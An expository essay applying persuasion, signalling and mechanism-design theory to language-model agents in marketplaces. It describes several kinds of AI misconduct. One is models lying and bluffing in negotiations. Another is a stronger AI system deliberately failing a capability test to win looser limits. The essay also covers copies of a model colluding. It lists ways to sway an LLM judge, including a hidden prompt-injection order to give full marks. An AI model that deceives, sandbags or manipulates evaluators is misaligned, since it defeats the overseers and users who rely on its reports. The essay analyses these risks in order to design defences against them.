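Unravelling can also fail because proof is expensive or because listeners don't draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple disclosure game revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A designer could correct for this by giving a buyer's agent a fixed rule, such as treating a bicycle without a report as if it had a low score.

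When no one can verify quality directly, a seller can guarantee something that the buyer can observe later. Suppose a sound frame has a 5 percent chance of breaking within six months and a bad one has a 50 percent chance. A promise to refund the $65 price costs the honest seller $3.25 on average and the dishonest one $32.50. Grossman shows that under certain conditions buyers should distrust anything less than a full warranty, for the same reason they should distrust silence.

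### What an agent could prove

Software agents can easily exchange some kinds of evidence. A bicycle shop could issue a credential stating that a frame with a certain serial number passed inspection, with a cryptographic signature like those on Google's payment mandates. The statement is only as reliable as the shop. The buyer's software should check the signature instead of leaving this to the language model, since fake credentials in plain text fooled several models in the Magentic Marketplace tests.

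Signed logs could also make it harder for agents to bluff about having a rival offer, as they often do when haggling over a price. If buyers routinely signed their offers, a seller's agent could show one, and an agent that mentioned an offer without showing it would seem to have none. The log would prove that someone made the offer but not that they meant it, so a seller could still ask a friend to make a fake one.

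An agent can also use cryptography to prove a fact without revealing everything behind it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a buyer's agent could show that its account covers a price of $65 without revealing the balance. With a cryptographic commitment, each agent could publish a scrambled version of its bid and reveal the bid later, and everyone could check that the bid hadn't changed.

None of these methods proves a reservation price, because that price depends on what the principal would accept. A signed mandate with a limit of $50 proves that the agent can't currently pay more, but the principal can later sign a higher one. This may be good for buyers. If they could prove their reservation prices, those with low ones would do so to get a better deal, and sellers would assume that everyone else would pay more. Buyers would lose their privacy one after another, as the bicycle sellers did.

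### The prosecutor's 60 percent

A speaker who fixes a reporting policy before learning the facts can persuade a listener who fully understands what the speaker is doing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of being guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the truth. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 percent of the time.

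The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always implicates the guilty and also implicates three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. An implicated defendant has exactly a one-half chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

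Even with the information, the judge's verdicts are correct in 70 of the 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. But she can't do better by ignoring the report. A prosecutor who could misreport the results would do worse, because he would claim that every defendant was implicated, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all.

The listener can also set a policy. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the sender's advantage comes partly from proposing first, as in bargaining, and not only from having private information. If the judge could commit in advance to convict only when she is at least 90 percent sure, the prosecutor's best investigation would convict one third of defendants, and about 97 percent of verdicts would be correct. Similarly, a buyer's agent could commit to never buying a bicycle without an inspection report.

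The study tested its argument with language models in 87 settings. It first screened five models on the 62 settings with known theoretical answers, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed. Their behaviour in long-term persuasion resembled long-term bargaining, as predicted. Because the researchers chose models whose behaviour already matched published theory, the result is better evidence that the new theory is consistent with the old than that ordinary agents behave this way.

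### Persuasion experiments without real commitment

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to design a test of how well models persuade one another. A sender model tried to move a receiver model toward a controversial claim, either with one message or over three rounds. The receiver rated its position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The claims came from 475 debates and arguments in existing collections. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it for moving a Llama-3.1-8B receiver toward the claim.

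| Sender | Llama receiver: one message | Llama receiver: three rounds | Mistral receiver: one message | Mistral receiver: three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | +0.23 | +1.27 | +1.48 | +1.81 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B before training** | −0.01 | +0.21 | +1.21 | +1.34 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B after training** | +0.03 | +0.38 | +1.45 | +1.67 |

Larger models were more persuasive, and training helped the small one even with a receiver it hadn't encountered in training. But the choice of receiver mattered more than the sender's size or training. With a single message, the untrained small model moved Mistral five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

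Such large shifts are hard to reconcile with a rational receiver. If you expect a message to make you more confident on average, you should be more confident already. The prosecutor can still win more convictions because the judge convicts once her belief in guilt reaches 50 percent, even though that belief averages 30 percent across all the cases. Jumps between points on the scale could explain some of the movement in the experiment, but Mistral was probably just easy to influence.

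The sender in the training set-up also saw the facts before it wrote, and nothing held it to a policy, so the test is closer to cheap talk than to the prosecutor's problem. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the theory with games about recommendation letters, courtrooms and policing. Its algorithm searched for the best instructions for each side, such as how much detail a professor's letter should include, and reproduced classic theoretical results. But the researchers themselves told the receiver the sender's policy, so the receiver didn't have to judge whether the stated policy was true.

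He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had the sender describe its own policy during the conversation. A car seller, for example, tells the buyer that if the car is bad, "assume I'm a liar 80% of the time", then describes the car and explains why the buyer should accept. In 100 scenarios, GPT-5 persuaded 98 percent of model listeners when it spelled out the calculation and 63 percent when it made a simple appeal. In a version where both sides had to work out the odds and payoffs themselves, its success rate rose from 83 to 96 percent when it explained the same reasoning in plain language.

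These rates show that the speech persuades listeners, but not that they should believe it. Suppose half of all cars are good. If the seller lies about 80 percent of the bad ones, hearing that a car is good should raise the buyer's estimate to 56 percent. If the seller lies about all of them, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. A seller who lies about every bad car can still claim to lie about only 80 percent, so the stated policy is itself cheap talk. The sender in this method chooses the stated odds to maximise persuasion. Listeners that accept such a speech are easier to exploit than ones that ignore it.

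Real listeners may also respond too weakly to evidence. A judge who shifts her belief only half as far as the evidence warrants would not convict unless the evidence justified a 70 percent belief in guilt, which would cut the prosecutor's best conviction rate from 60 to 43 percent. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade listeners with various biases of this kind. These models shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more, on average, than models trained with rational listeners alone.

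### Can a deployed model commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of realistic commitment. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. In both of these, someone other than the speaker enforces the rule.

An ordinary language agent has no such enforcer. Its operator can hide the system prompt or change it between conversations. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that model advisers can't commit to a policy that outsiders have verified. An independent host could run the agent and certify which model and prompt produced each message. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt, which would change if anyone edited the text.

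A fixed prompt doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. In the advice game, models added their bias even when the prompt stressed honesty, and GPT-5.1 often recommended sponsored flights when told to serve only the customer. It is better to commit to measured behaviour. A host could give the frozen agent descriptions of 1,000 bicycles and publish how often it says a cracked frame is sound. This is an advantage of software, since no one can test a human prosecutor this way. The host would also have to control what the agent sees, because otherwise the operator could remove the crack from the description.

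Imperfect commitment can be enough, up to a point. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official report follows its announced policy with some probability, and otherwise an interested party chooses the message. The listener can't tell which has happened. Suppose the prosecutor chooses the message 20 percent of the time and always implicates the defendant. The official policy can make up for this by implicating only two in seven of the innocent, instead of three, and the judge still convicts 60 percent of the time.

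Once the prosecutor can override more than 43 percent of reports, no policy is strict enough to make the judge convict. Even if the official investigation never implicated an innocent person, an implicated defendant would more likely be innocent than guilty. Similarly, occasional tampering with sellers' agents in a marketplace may do little harm if the published standards account for it, but credibility can collapse suddenly when tampering becomes more common.

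### Reputation, and whose it is

A persistent identity lets listeners compare an agent's message with its past ones and punish a lie later. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, describe reputations and brand names as private ways to make people keep their contracts when no outside party can enforce them. In Spence's account of signalling, job seekers appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal has to substitute for one.

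Reputation works much like a deposit. Suppose again that a lie earns a seller $30 and the marketplace catches 40 percent of lies, but it bans the liars it catches instead of keeping their deposits. The ban deters lying only if it costs the seller more than $75 in future profits. A seller who earns $10 a deal must therefore expect at least eight more deals for the ban to work.

The ban deters almost no one if the seller can return under a new name for $5. A marketplace could make new names more expensive, for example by making newcomers accept $10 less on each of their first eight sales, which would add $80 to the cost of a fresh start. Honest newcomers would have to pay this too, which would protect established sellers from competition.

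Copying an agent can weaken or strengthen reputation, depending on whether the copies share a name. An operator with 100 agents under separate names can have some of them praise the others and let one lie at a time, losing only that agent's name when the marketplace catches it. If all 100 trade under one name, a single lie puts every copy's profits at risk. The marketplace therefore needs to know which agents have the same owner, even if customers don't need to.

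Ratings are also only as reliable as the raters' ability to detect lies. An undiscovered bluff doesn't damage the liar's reputation, which may be why GPT-5.2 got such good ratings in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations despite lying often.

If an agent keeps its name when its model or prompt changes, its record describes software that no longer exists. The owner's incentives may stay the same, though, since the owner still loses future profits if customers leave. A marketplace could therefore attach bans and unpaid debts to the owner permanently, but restart the record of how often the agent's statements proved true whenever the owner changes the model or prompt.

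## Can the rules of an exchange make honest talk pay?

Honest talk benefits the speaker when the rules stop others from using what they hear against them. A buyer who tells a seller the most she would pay will usually pay close to that amount. In some auctions she can bid the same amount and pay much less, because other people's bids set the price.

Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) defines it as the messages each party may send and an outcome function, which turns every combination of messages into a result, such as who gets the bicycle and who pays what. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting the truth. In the strong version, truth is best whatever the others report, and in the weaker version it is best on average if the others are also truthful. Designers usually also want participation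 to be voluntary, so that nobody who takes part expects to end up worse off than by staying away.

### Why truth is the best bid in a second-price auction

Three agents bid for a bicycle that is worth $40, $65 and $90 to their respective principals. Each submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid truthfully, the agent that bids $90 wins, pays $65 and gains $25.

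The agent that bid $90 can't do better with a different bid, because any bid above $65 wins the bicycle at the same price and any bid below $65 loses it. The agent that bid $65 could win only by bidding more than $90, and it would then pay $90 for a bicycle it values at $65.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let v be the bidder's value and r the highest rival bid. If she wins, she pays r and gains v − r, whatever she bid, so she wants to win when r is below v and lose when it is above. Bidding v achieves both. Bidding more would add only wins that lose money, and bidding less would give up only wins that make money. Since losers pay nothing, a bidder who bids v cannot lose money by taking part.

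If winners paid their own bids instead, the $90 agent would have to guess what the others would offer and bid just above it. The second-price rule removes the need to guess, but bidders have to trust the auctioneer. A seller who saw the $90 bid could invent a rival bid of $89 to raise the price.

### The revelation principle

A designer might hope that long conversations or many rounds of offers could achieve something that a single truthful report can't. The revelation principle, which Novikov dates to between 1973 and 1979, shows that they can't, at least among rational parties. The proof is short:

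1. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it.
2. Build a new mechanism in which each party reports what it knows to a program. The program sends the messages that the old equilibrium strategies call for and applies the old outcome function.
3. Suppose a buyer whose value is $90 could gain by reporting $70. The program would then send the messages of a $70 buyer.
4. The buyer could have sent those messages herself under the old rules. If that had been profitable, the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. So she can't gain by lying, and if everyone tells the truth, the result is the same as before.

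In a simple form of bargaining, the buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of her value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of his cost plus $25. A buyer with a value of $90 therefore bids $68.33, a seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67, and they trade at $60. In the new mechanism, a program applies these formulas to the value and cost they report. If the buyer reports $90, the program bids $68.33 for her. She has no reason to lie, because the program already makes the bid she would have chosen herself.

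This lets theorists find the limits of every possible exchange by studying only truthful reports. The truthful equilibrium may not be the only one, though, and the program works only if its designer knows the right strategies.

### What private information costs in bargaining

With the same rules, a buyer who values the item at $60 bids $48.33, and a seller who values it at $40 asks for $51.67, so they fail to trade and lose a surplus of $20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's value is private and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary mechanism can produce every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

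This is because traders will be truthful only if they keep some of the gains. A buyer with a value of $61 could copy a $60 buyer and gain $1 more from each trade, so the rules must leave her at least that much better off than the $60 buyer. Each trade by a buyer with value v therefore increases what all buyers with higher values must receive. Averaged over all buyers, this increase is $100 − v per trade. By the same argument, a trade by a seller with cost c increases what sellers must receive by an average of c. Together, the two sides must keep an average of $100 − (v − c) per trade, but a trade creates only v − c, so a mechanism can finance itself only if v − c averages at least $50 across its trades.

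If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost is only $33.33. A designer can raise it by refusing the trades with the smallest gaps, which create the least surplus and require the largest payments. If the minimum gap is g, the average is g + (100 − g)/3, which reaches $50 when g is $25. The best rule therefore allows a trade only if the gap is at least $25, a quarter of the range. The midpoint rule does this in the equilibrium above.

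On a scale from 0 to 1, the average surplus would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place. The best rule achieves 9/64, or about 84 percent of that. Half of all pairs could trade profitably, but only 28 percent of all pairs trade under this rule.

The limit doesn't apply if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If sellers' costs are always below $50 and buyers' values are always above it, every trade will happen at a fixed price of $50.

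### Letting a model read the reports

A bid can't easily express conditions such as "I'd pay more if the lights are included, but I can only collect it on Saturday." *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes letting the parties write whatever they like. A language model then reads what they wrote, chooses the outcome and sets the payments.

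Its central example combines two facts, such as whether a wheel and a frame are each metric or imperial. The parts fit if both are metric or both are imperial. An adviser who has inspected only the wheel can't tell whether they fit, so a forecast of 50 percent would be uninformative. But "the wheel is metric" is useful to a model that can combine it with a report on the frame. If three advisers inspect each part, the model can also follow the majority and disregard one mistaken or dishonest report.

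The proposal makes honesty an equilibrium under two demanding conditions. The model must understand the situation accurately enough, and the advisers' information must overlap enough that the others can make up for any one adviser.

### Keeping advisers away from the answer key

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a later paper by the same author, identifies a weakness in this design. In its example, a company asks several contractors how they would move its computer systems. If a single model reads the proposals, hires a contractor, judges the work and sets the payment, the winning proposal can influence how the model judges its success. The paper argues that a report should affect the decision but should not determine the answer it is scored against.

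A contractor could sway the model in several ways:

- Use prompt injection, such as a hidden order to give the proposal full marks.
- Change the order or presentation of the facts without adding any information.
- Imitate the model's own style, since models used as judges tend to prefer text they wrote themselves.
- Supply the summary or scoring guide that the model will later use.
- Write what a model with a known bias wants to read.

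Della Penna's fix is to separate the tasks. Software first turns each proposal into a standard record of claims, evidence and forecasts, so that honest proposals that differ only in wording produce the same record. The company then uses all the records to choose a contractor. It pays for the advice according to evidence that the contractor's own report can't alter, such as hidden tests or a later audit. Finally, a model uses the official record to explain the decision, without reconsidering it.

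The separation will rarely be perfect, so Della Penna calculates how much influence the design can tolerate. Honest advice remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more an honest adviser earns than a dishonest one under a clean evaluation, and D is the most the adviser could gain outside the payment by steering the decision. L is the difference between the highest and lowest payments. The leakage, ε, is the most that any result's probability can differ between the actual evaluation and a clean one. The 2 appears because a faulty evaluation can both underpay an honest adviser and overpay a dishonest one.

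For example, let γ be $20, D be $5 and L be $100. With leakage of 0.05, the right side is $15, so honesty pays. With leakage of 0.10, it is $25, and the guarantee fails. Larger payments don't help in the second case, because they increase the reward for manipulation as fast as the reward for honesty. Random audits restore the guarantee if the company uses the clean evaluation more than a quarter of the time and the adviser can't predict when.

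The separation also helps in large groups. Suppose 21 advisers inspect the wheel, another 21 inspect the frame, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If everyone's pay depends on the group's final answer, lying lowers an adviser's expected pay by at most about 3 percent of the stake, because one report rarely changes the result. If each adviser instead earns the stake by agreeing with the majority of the others who inspected the same part, lying lowers expected pay by about 37 percent of the stake.

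The second scheme fails if those others agree to lie, or if one owner controls several of them. Della Penna acknowledges that the repair doesn't prevent collusion, and that separate calls to one model may share biases. The work is theoretical, and it proposes experiments to measure leakage but doesn't run them.

### What the A2A and MCP study enforced

Agents already have common standards for exchanging messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. Neither standard checks whether a negotiation makes sense. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed a program to sit between the agents and enforce the rules of a particular exchange.

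In bargaining, the program sends back an offer if it comes out of turn, changes the deadline or divides more goods than exist. It lets through some odd but legal moves with a warning, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one. In an auction, the rules hide each bid from the other bidders and use a cryptographic commitment to stop anyone from changing a bid later.

The researchers tested two small open models, with 30 trials per condition. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, one agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other valued B twice as much as A. Their combined value is highest when each takes all of its preferred good, and an even split of both goods yields 75 percent of that maximum.

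| Model and rules | Agreements | Share of possible value when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, free conversation | 90% | 75% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, fixed message format | 100% | 76% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, format and checking program | 100% | 78% |
| **Llama 4 Scout**, free conversation | 93% | 76% |
| **Llama 4 Scout**, fixed message format | 100% | 84% |
| **Llama 4 Scout**, format and checking program | 100% | 83% |

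The checking program made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but hardly changed the average. It could reject illegal offers but couldn't make an agent look for better trades. The gain in agreements is partly an artefact of scoring, because two of the three failures recorded for Llama 3.1 were agreements that the software had missed.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction in which the highest value was $90. The agent with that value won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids from $75 to $100. The researchers conclude that a mechanism's guarantee of truthfulness doesn't automatically carry over to the models using it.

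That is correct, but the contrast between 100 and 3 percent exaggerates the problem. If the nearest rival bid $65, every bid from $75 to $100 won at the same price, so the errors cost nothing. They would matter against a rival who bid $85 or $95. Scout's perfect bids don't show that it understood the auction either, since it may have just repeated the value in its prompt. A useful test would be to make winners pay their own bids and see whether an agent still bids $90, which would show that it was ignoring the rules.

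In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs among themselves. Only one of 24 attempts succeeded. The software gave every group the same strict instructions, so this result can't be used to judge whether structure helps.

### When the agent's abilities are unknown too

So far, each party has hidden only what it knows or wants. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) add uncertainty about what an AI agent can do. They also let the agent act after it reports, so the rules must make it both honest and obedient. Otherwise, for example, an agent might pretend to be harmless and then misuse the permissions it receives.

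The main assumption is that an agent can hide an ability, like the pianist in Sobel's example, but can't fake one. The revelation principle still holds under this restriction, so the designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which agents report truthfully and follow the recommendation.

Their examples use the same losses as the earlier bridge game, but now the agent spends the money itself. Suppose the engineer has a bias of 0.12 and the treasurer lets her spend any amount up to a limit. The treasurer should set the limit to the average need in the cases where it stops her from spending more, which works out to 1 minus the bias, or 0.88. The treasurer's expected loss is then 0.012, compared with 0.035 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, and the engineer does better too. Limiting an agent's actions can therefore work better than trying to get more accurate advice from it.

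Now suppose the designer tests an AI system and sets its limit according to the score. A weaker system can take actions up to 0.8 and a stronger one up to 1. The formula from Bergemann, Koh and Morris gives these results:

| | Best limit for the weaker system | Best limit for the stronger system | Would the stronger system hide its ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger system is less biased** (0.1 against 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.9 | No |
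| **Stronger system is more biased** (0.3 against 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |

In the first case, the designer does as well with the test as with full knowledge, because the stronger system passes to get more freedom and the weaker one can't pass. In the second case, the stronger system would fail on purpose to get the looser limit, so the designer can do no better than give both systems the same limit, which is about 0.78 if the two are equally likely. The test then doesn't help set limits, however accurately it measures what a system shows.

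These results depend on knowing how bias changes with ability, which developers are unsure about. Tests can also be easier to fake than the model assumes, because a system that has memorised the answers can pass without having the ability. The designer therefore needs fresh tasks. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to agents whose current behaviour affects their later permissions, which is closer to how companies release AI systems.

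### Paying agents to check one another

Bergemann, Koh and Morris also show how agents can discipline one another when nobody can verify their reports. In a bicycle version of their example, two agents inspect a frame that is equally likely to be sound or cracked. Neither sees a crack if the frame is sound, but if it is cracked, exactly one of them, chosen at random, sees the crack. Each wants the sale to go ahead, which happens only if neither reports a crack.

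The designer scores each agent by how well its report predicts the other's. An agent that saw the crack knows that the other didn't. On the scale used in the example, it expects a score of 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it hides the crack, a difference of 2/9. If each point is worth k dollars and the sale is worth $10 to the agent, honesty pays when 2k/9 is more than 10, which means k must be more than 45. An agent that saw no crack also does best by saying so.

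But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. In another, one agent always reports a crack and the other never does, whatever they see. Neither would gain by changing its report alone, and the agent that always reports a crack earns more than under honesty. Bergemann, Koh and Morris mostly require only that the desired behaviour be one possible equilibrium, and leave preventing collusion for later work.

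Such equilibria have caused trouble in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers quickly coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth. People given no incentive to be truthful reported more honestly.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that, in its scoring system for language models, no equilibrium gives a participant a higher score than honesty does. This removes the temptation the online workers faced, but it doesn't guarantee that models will find the honest equilibrium. Bergemann, Koh and Morris report that training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

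### Which guarantees survive real models

A guarantee is more robust when it depends on fewer assumptions about the agents. If software rejects every payment above $90, the limit holds whether the agent is confused, honest or colluding. A second-price auction depends more on how the agents behave, because a bidder who makes a mistake can lose money, even though the mistake doesn't change what the others should bid. The 84 percent result in bargaining depends on both sides following equilibrium strategies, so it can fail if a change of wording alters how either side plays.

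A guarantee that no agent can gain by lying alone may not hold up when agents share a model, because they may lie together. In the bicycle auction, the $65 agent could help the $90 agent by bidding nothing. The price would fall to $40, and the two agents together would gain the $25 that the seller lost. Copies of one model might reach such an arrangement more easily than unrelated agents. Under peer scoring, copies can also make the same mistake and reward one another for it. Hidden tests and later inspections still work, since they don't depend on the copies' opinions.

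Agents can also be too honest, as they often are in the advice experiments. Under the midpoint rule, two honest agents make every worthwhile trade, which is more than Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit allows for strategic agents, but honest agents are easy to exploit. The table uses values and costs from $0 to $100. In the second row, the buyer bids two thirds of her value, which is her best strategy against an honest seller.

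| Rule and behaviour | Share of possible surplus | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midpoint, both honest** | 100% | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| **Midpoint, only the buyer strategic** | 89% | $11.11 | $3.70 |
| **Midpoint, both strategic** | 84% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| **Fixed price of $50** | 75% | $6.25 | $6.25 |

With a fixed price, each agent only has to say whether it accepts, and neither can gain by misreporting. The fixed price gives up some surplus but protects the honest seller. A marketplace whose users bring agents of very different skill could reasonably prefer this rule if it can set a sensible price.

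Experiments can show which row describes a given pair of agents. The outcome function is a program, so a researcher can replace an agent's report with every possible alternative and calculate how much the best lie would have earned. The problem is in the rules if a lie would have earned more than the truth, and in the agent if it lied even though the truth was best.

The researcher can then reword the rules without changing them and see whether behaviour changes. *Engineering Simplicity* tests prompts that help models reason through a second-price auction without revealing the best strategy. If a model judges the reports, the researcher can vary the paid adviser's report while holding the decision fixed and measure how much the evaluation changes. This test can reveal leakage but can't rule it out. Della Penna therefore suggests adding controlled randomness to the evaluation, which limits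 the effect of any one report but also makes the payment a less accurate measure of good advice.

Tests should also include copies of one model, mixtures of models, and an agent trained to exploit the rules, like the buyer in the earlier training experiments. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change how it bargains without any visible change in the protocol, so a marketplace would need to repeat the tests after each model update.
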